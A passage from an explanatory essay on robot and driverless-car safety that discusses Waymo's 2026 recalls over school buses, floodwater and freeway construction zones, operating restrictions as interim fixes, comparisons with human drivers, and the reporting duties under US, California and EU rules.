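From an engineering perspective, Sinha and colleagues argue for safety decisions at every stage of development, and call it a misconception that developers can deal with safety after building a capable robot. Training data that contain only successes teach a robot little about danger, but recording dangerous situations may put people at risk. Hardware limits what software can do. Monitors and human helpers provide a final layer of protection.

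They also warn that mismatches between software layers can cause unsafe behaviour that neither layer would cause alone. A very similar clash led to the school-bus recall.

The claim that safety can't be added later is too strong if taken literally, since Li and colleagues trained a finished model to respect users' preferences. But most of the gain disappeared when the layout of the scene changed, which suggests that behavior learned in late training can be rather fragile. And some things, such as a missing sensor, can't be added later without rebuilding the robot.

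The two papers disagree less than their slogans suggest. Sinha and colleagues grant that no training will cover every situation, and want evaluation to continue during deployment and to distinguish severe failures from minor ones. Van Lier and colleagues put technical reliability first in their sequence. Both want people to be able to anticipate what a robot will do. They differ mainly on where the rest of the safety should come from. *Acceptable Misalignment* relies more on the place, the rules and the people around the robot, while Sinha's group relies more on the robot itself. Engineering can reduce the remaining risk, but it can't determine whether a school district should have to accept it.

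### Better than a human

Before deciding on the school-bus recall, Waymo's Safety Board reviewed how often human drivers illegally pass school buses, according to the report to NHTSA. A company committee had started analysing the comparative risk a month earlier. The report doesn't include the human rate or explain how much weight the board gave it. The board chose a recall even though Waymo knew of no related collisions.

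There is a good case for comparing robots with people. Refusing robotaxis until they are perfect leaves the driving to humans, who kill and injure many people. Waymo's cars have a low rate of injury-causing crashes, so if a city removed them because of a fault that had injured nobody, and every passenger switched to a human driver, more people would probably get hurt. The comparison also gives regulators something to measure, which the word "acceptable" alone doesn't.

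But a car could be far safer than a human overall and still be worse around school buses, where the people at risk are children who gain nothing from its careful driving elsewhere. The average human driver is also a low standard, since the average includes people who are drunk or looking at their phones. In AJC's *Waymo resumes robotaxi service in Atlanta after flash flood pause* (2026), Amy Witherite, a personal injury lawyer with an obvious interest in the matter, proposed that Waymo should have to show it can handle ordinary road conditions, as anyone who wants a driving licence in Georgia must. That would test each necessary skill separately, so good motorway driving couldn't make up for driving into floods.

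Human performance is sometimes too poor to serve as the standard for robots. Most of the vehicles that passed the stopped bus on East Oltorf Street had human drivers, so a standard of "no worse than the other cars" would have excused the Waymo.

A software fault may also be present in 3,067 cars at once, whereas one driver's misunderstanding of the law affects only that person's driving. But the company can correct all of those cars in under two weeks, faster than any police force could correct that many drivers.

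Comparing robots with humans is most useful for deciding whether a fleet of driverless vehicles should be allowed on the road. A favorable comparison is a poor reason to leave a known fault uncorrected when it is cheap to fix. The comparison hardly works yet for household robots, because nobody records how often human cleaners make similar mistakes, such as throwing away children's drawings.

### Keeping the robot out of the situation

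Companies can also reduce a risk by restricting when and where a robot works, and a restriction can take effect before anyone has found the cause of the problem. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo detected floodwater on a road with a 40 mph limit, slowed down and drove into the flooded section, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). The same day, Waymo used weather controls and map changes to keep its cars away from faster roads when flooding was likely. Four days later, it decided to recall 3,791 vehicles, with the full remedy still in development. In the school bus case, eight weeks passed between the first known event and the day every car had the fix.

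NHTSA treated the restriction as a stopgap. Its letter of 11 May, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), required Waymo to file an amended report describing the actual remedy.

The restriction soon failed. When storms hit Atlanta on 20 May, another empty Waymo drove into a flooded road and got stuck, according to Transport Topics' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk*. Waymo said the street flooded before anyone had issued a flash-flood advisory, although it said advisories were only one of its inputs (AJC, *Waymo Atlanta operations paused after robotaxis got stuck in flash floods*, 2026). The company didn't answer a question about floods with other causes, such as a burst water main. A restriction like this works only if somebody recognises the dangerous conditions before the car reaches them, because the car lacks the skill to handle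 them itself.

Freeway construction zones caused trouble for longer, because Waymo had to decide when to lift each restriction. NHTSA's file on the spring recall and later news reports give this sequence:

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | Six cars in Phoenix drive past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones. Waymo restricts freeway driving until it has improved how its cars respond to closures. |
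| 18 May | Seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drive between cones into lanes under construction. |
| 19 May | Waymo restricts freeway driving again, until it can find and address the causes. |
| 16–29 June | All driverless cars get new software. Freeway driving starts to resume on 25 June. |
| 1 October – 9 November | Eleven more incidents occur in closed lanes. |
| 11 November | California bars Waymo from its freeways. Waymo then stops freeway rides in every city. |

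Waymo twice lifted a restriction after making changes, and each time its cars entered closed lanes again. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) describes the October and November incidents. These began more than three months after freeway driving resumed, so even a summer without incidents would have been weak evidence that the problem was fixed. Lifting a restriction is in practice a new release and needs the same testing.

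In November, the DMV took over part of that decision. It called Waymo's freeway driving "an imminent hazard to public safety" and banned it until the company demonstrates effective corrections, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* adds that the DMV wants proof that the cars can reliably handle construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards, and has set no timetable. Waymo called the episodes "largely isolated incidents" and said the cars on Route 101 had caused no injuries or collisions. That may be true, but workers on foot in a closed lane can reasonably expect no traffic.

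Waymo announced two more recalls on 20 November, as Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports. One covers the closed freeway lanes, and the interim remedy is again to keep the cars off freeways. The other covers cars that didn't stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand, a fault Waymo had already fixed with software. Each recall applies to 4,488 vehicles, according to Rivers.

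Restrictions have drawbacks that a count of incidents leaves out. Trips take longer, and a car that avoids the freeway spends more time near pedestrians. Austin's schools wanted more than eight hours a day free of Waymos. A narrower rule, such as avoiding streets with school-bus stops at pick-up times, might have given most of the protection with much less disruption, though it would not have covered buses that run late.

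### Who has to report, and what

Several laws require companies to report or act on problems after release, but most cover injuries, defects or offences. The table shows how they apply to a vehicle that illegally passes a school bus without crashing, and to a household robot that throws away a child's drawing.

| Rule | Status on 5 December 2026 | Illegal bus pass, no crash | Discarded drawing |
|---|---|---|---|
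| US crash-reporting order for automated vehicles | In force, as amended in June 2025 | Not covered | Not covered |
| US vehicle recall law | In force | Covered if it amounts to a safety defect | Not covered |
| California notices of noncompliance | In force since 1 July 2026 | Covered if police issue a notice | Not covered |
| EU Machinery Regulation | Applies from 20 January 2027 | Not covered, as it excludes cars | Probably not covered |
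| EU AI Act duties for high-risk systems | Postponed to 2027 and 2028 | Mostly not covered | Probably not covered |

NHTSA's Standing General Order 2021-01 requires companies to report certain crashes of automated vehicles, the more serious ones within days. A car that passes a school bus without touching anyone doesn't trigger a report, so NHTSA had to request information about such incidents from Waymo in its investigation.

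Recall law applies more widely, because a defect can be a safety risk before it has hurt anyone. None of the construction-zone or school-bus incidents behind Waymo's recalls is known to have caused an injury. A manufacturer must report a safety defect within five working days of determining that it exists, so the timing depends heavily on how quickly the company decides. After the recall, it must file eight quarterly reports and then three annual ones, as NHTSA reminded Waymo in *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026). According to the letter, the first quarter starts when the company notifies purchasers, a rule that fits a robotaxi fleet badly because Waymo has no purchasers to notify.

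California's notices close a gap familiar to Austin's police. Under a 2024 law, an officer who sees a driverless car break a traffic rule can issue a notice to its manufacturer, which must pass it to the DMV. The DMV can then use its power over permits, which matters more to a company than a fine. But an officer has to see the offence, and can't issue a notice for legal driving that frightens people.

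The EU's Machinery Regulation, adopted in 2023, comes closer to addressing expectation gaps. It requires designers to consider the psychological stress of working alongside a machine and, where relevant, to have machines with self-evolving behaviour communicate their planned actions to operators. Where the risks justify it, manufacturers must also test samples of products already on the market and keep a register of complaints. These rules start to apply in six weeks. Until then, new machines fall under the Machinery Directive of 2006, which was not written with robots that learn at home in mind.

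The AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems to monitor them throughout their lifetime and to report serious incidents, such as death, serious damage to health or property, or violations of fundamental rights. An amendment has postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). The later date is for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. Even then, the duties will apply to a household robot only if it counts as high-risk, and few people would call a lost drawing serious damage to property.

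Private records help a little. The Machine Record is a public register of incidents involving commercial robots. Its entry *NHTSA opened a recall query* covers the agency's school-bus query and is labeled "No harm". The entry relies on three press reports, and a register built this way will mostly contain incidents that journalists have noticed. A family could report the lost drawing themselves, but the manufacturer has no duty to report it or to find out how many other families have lost one.
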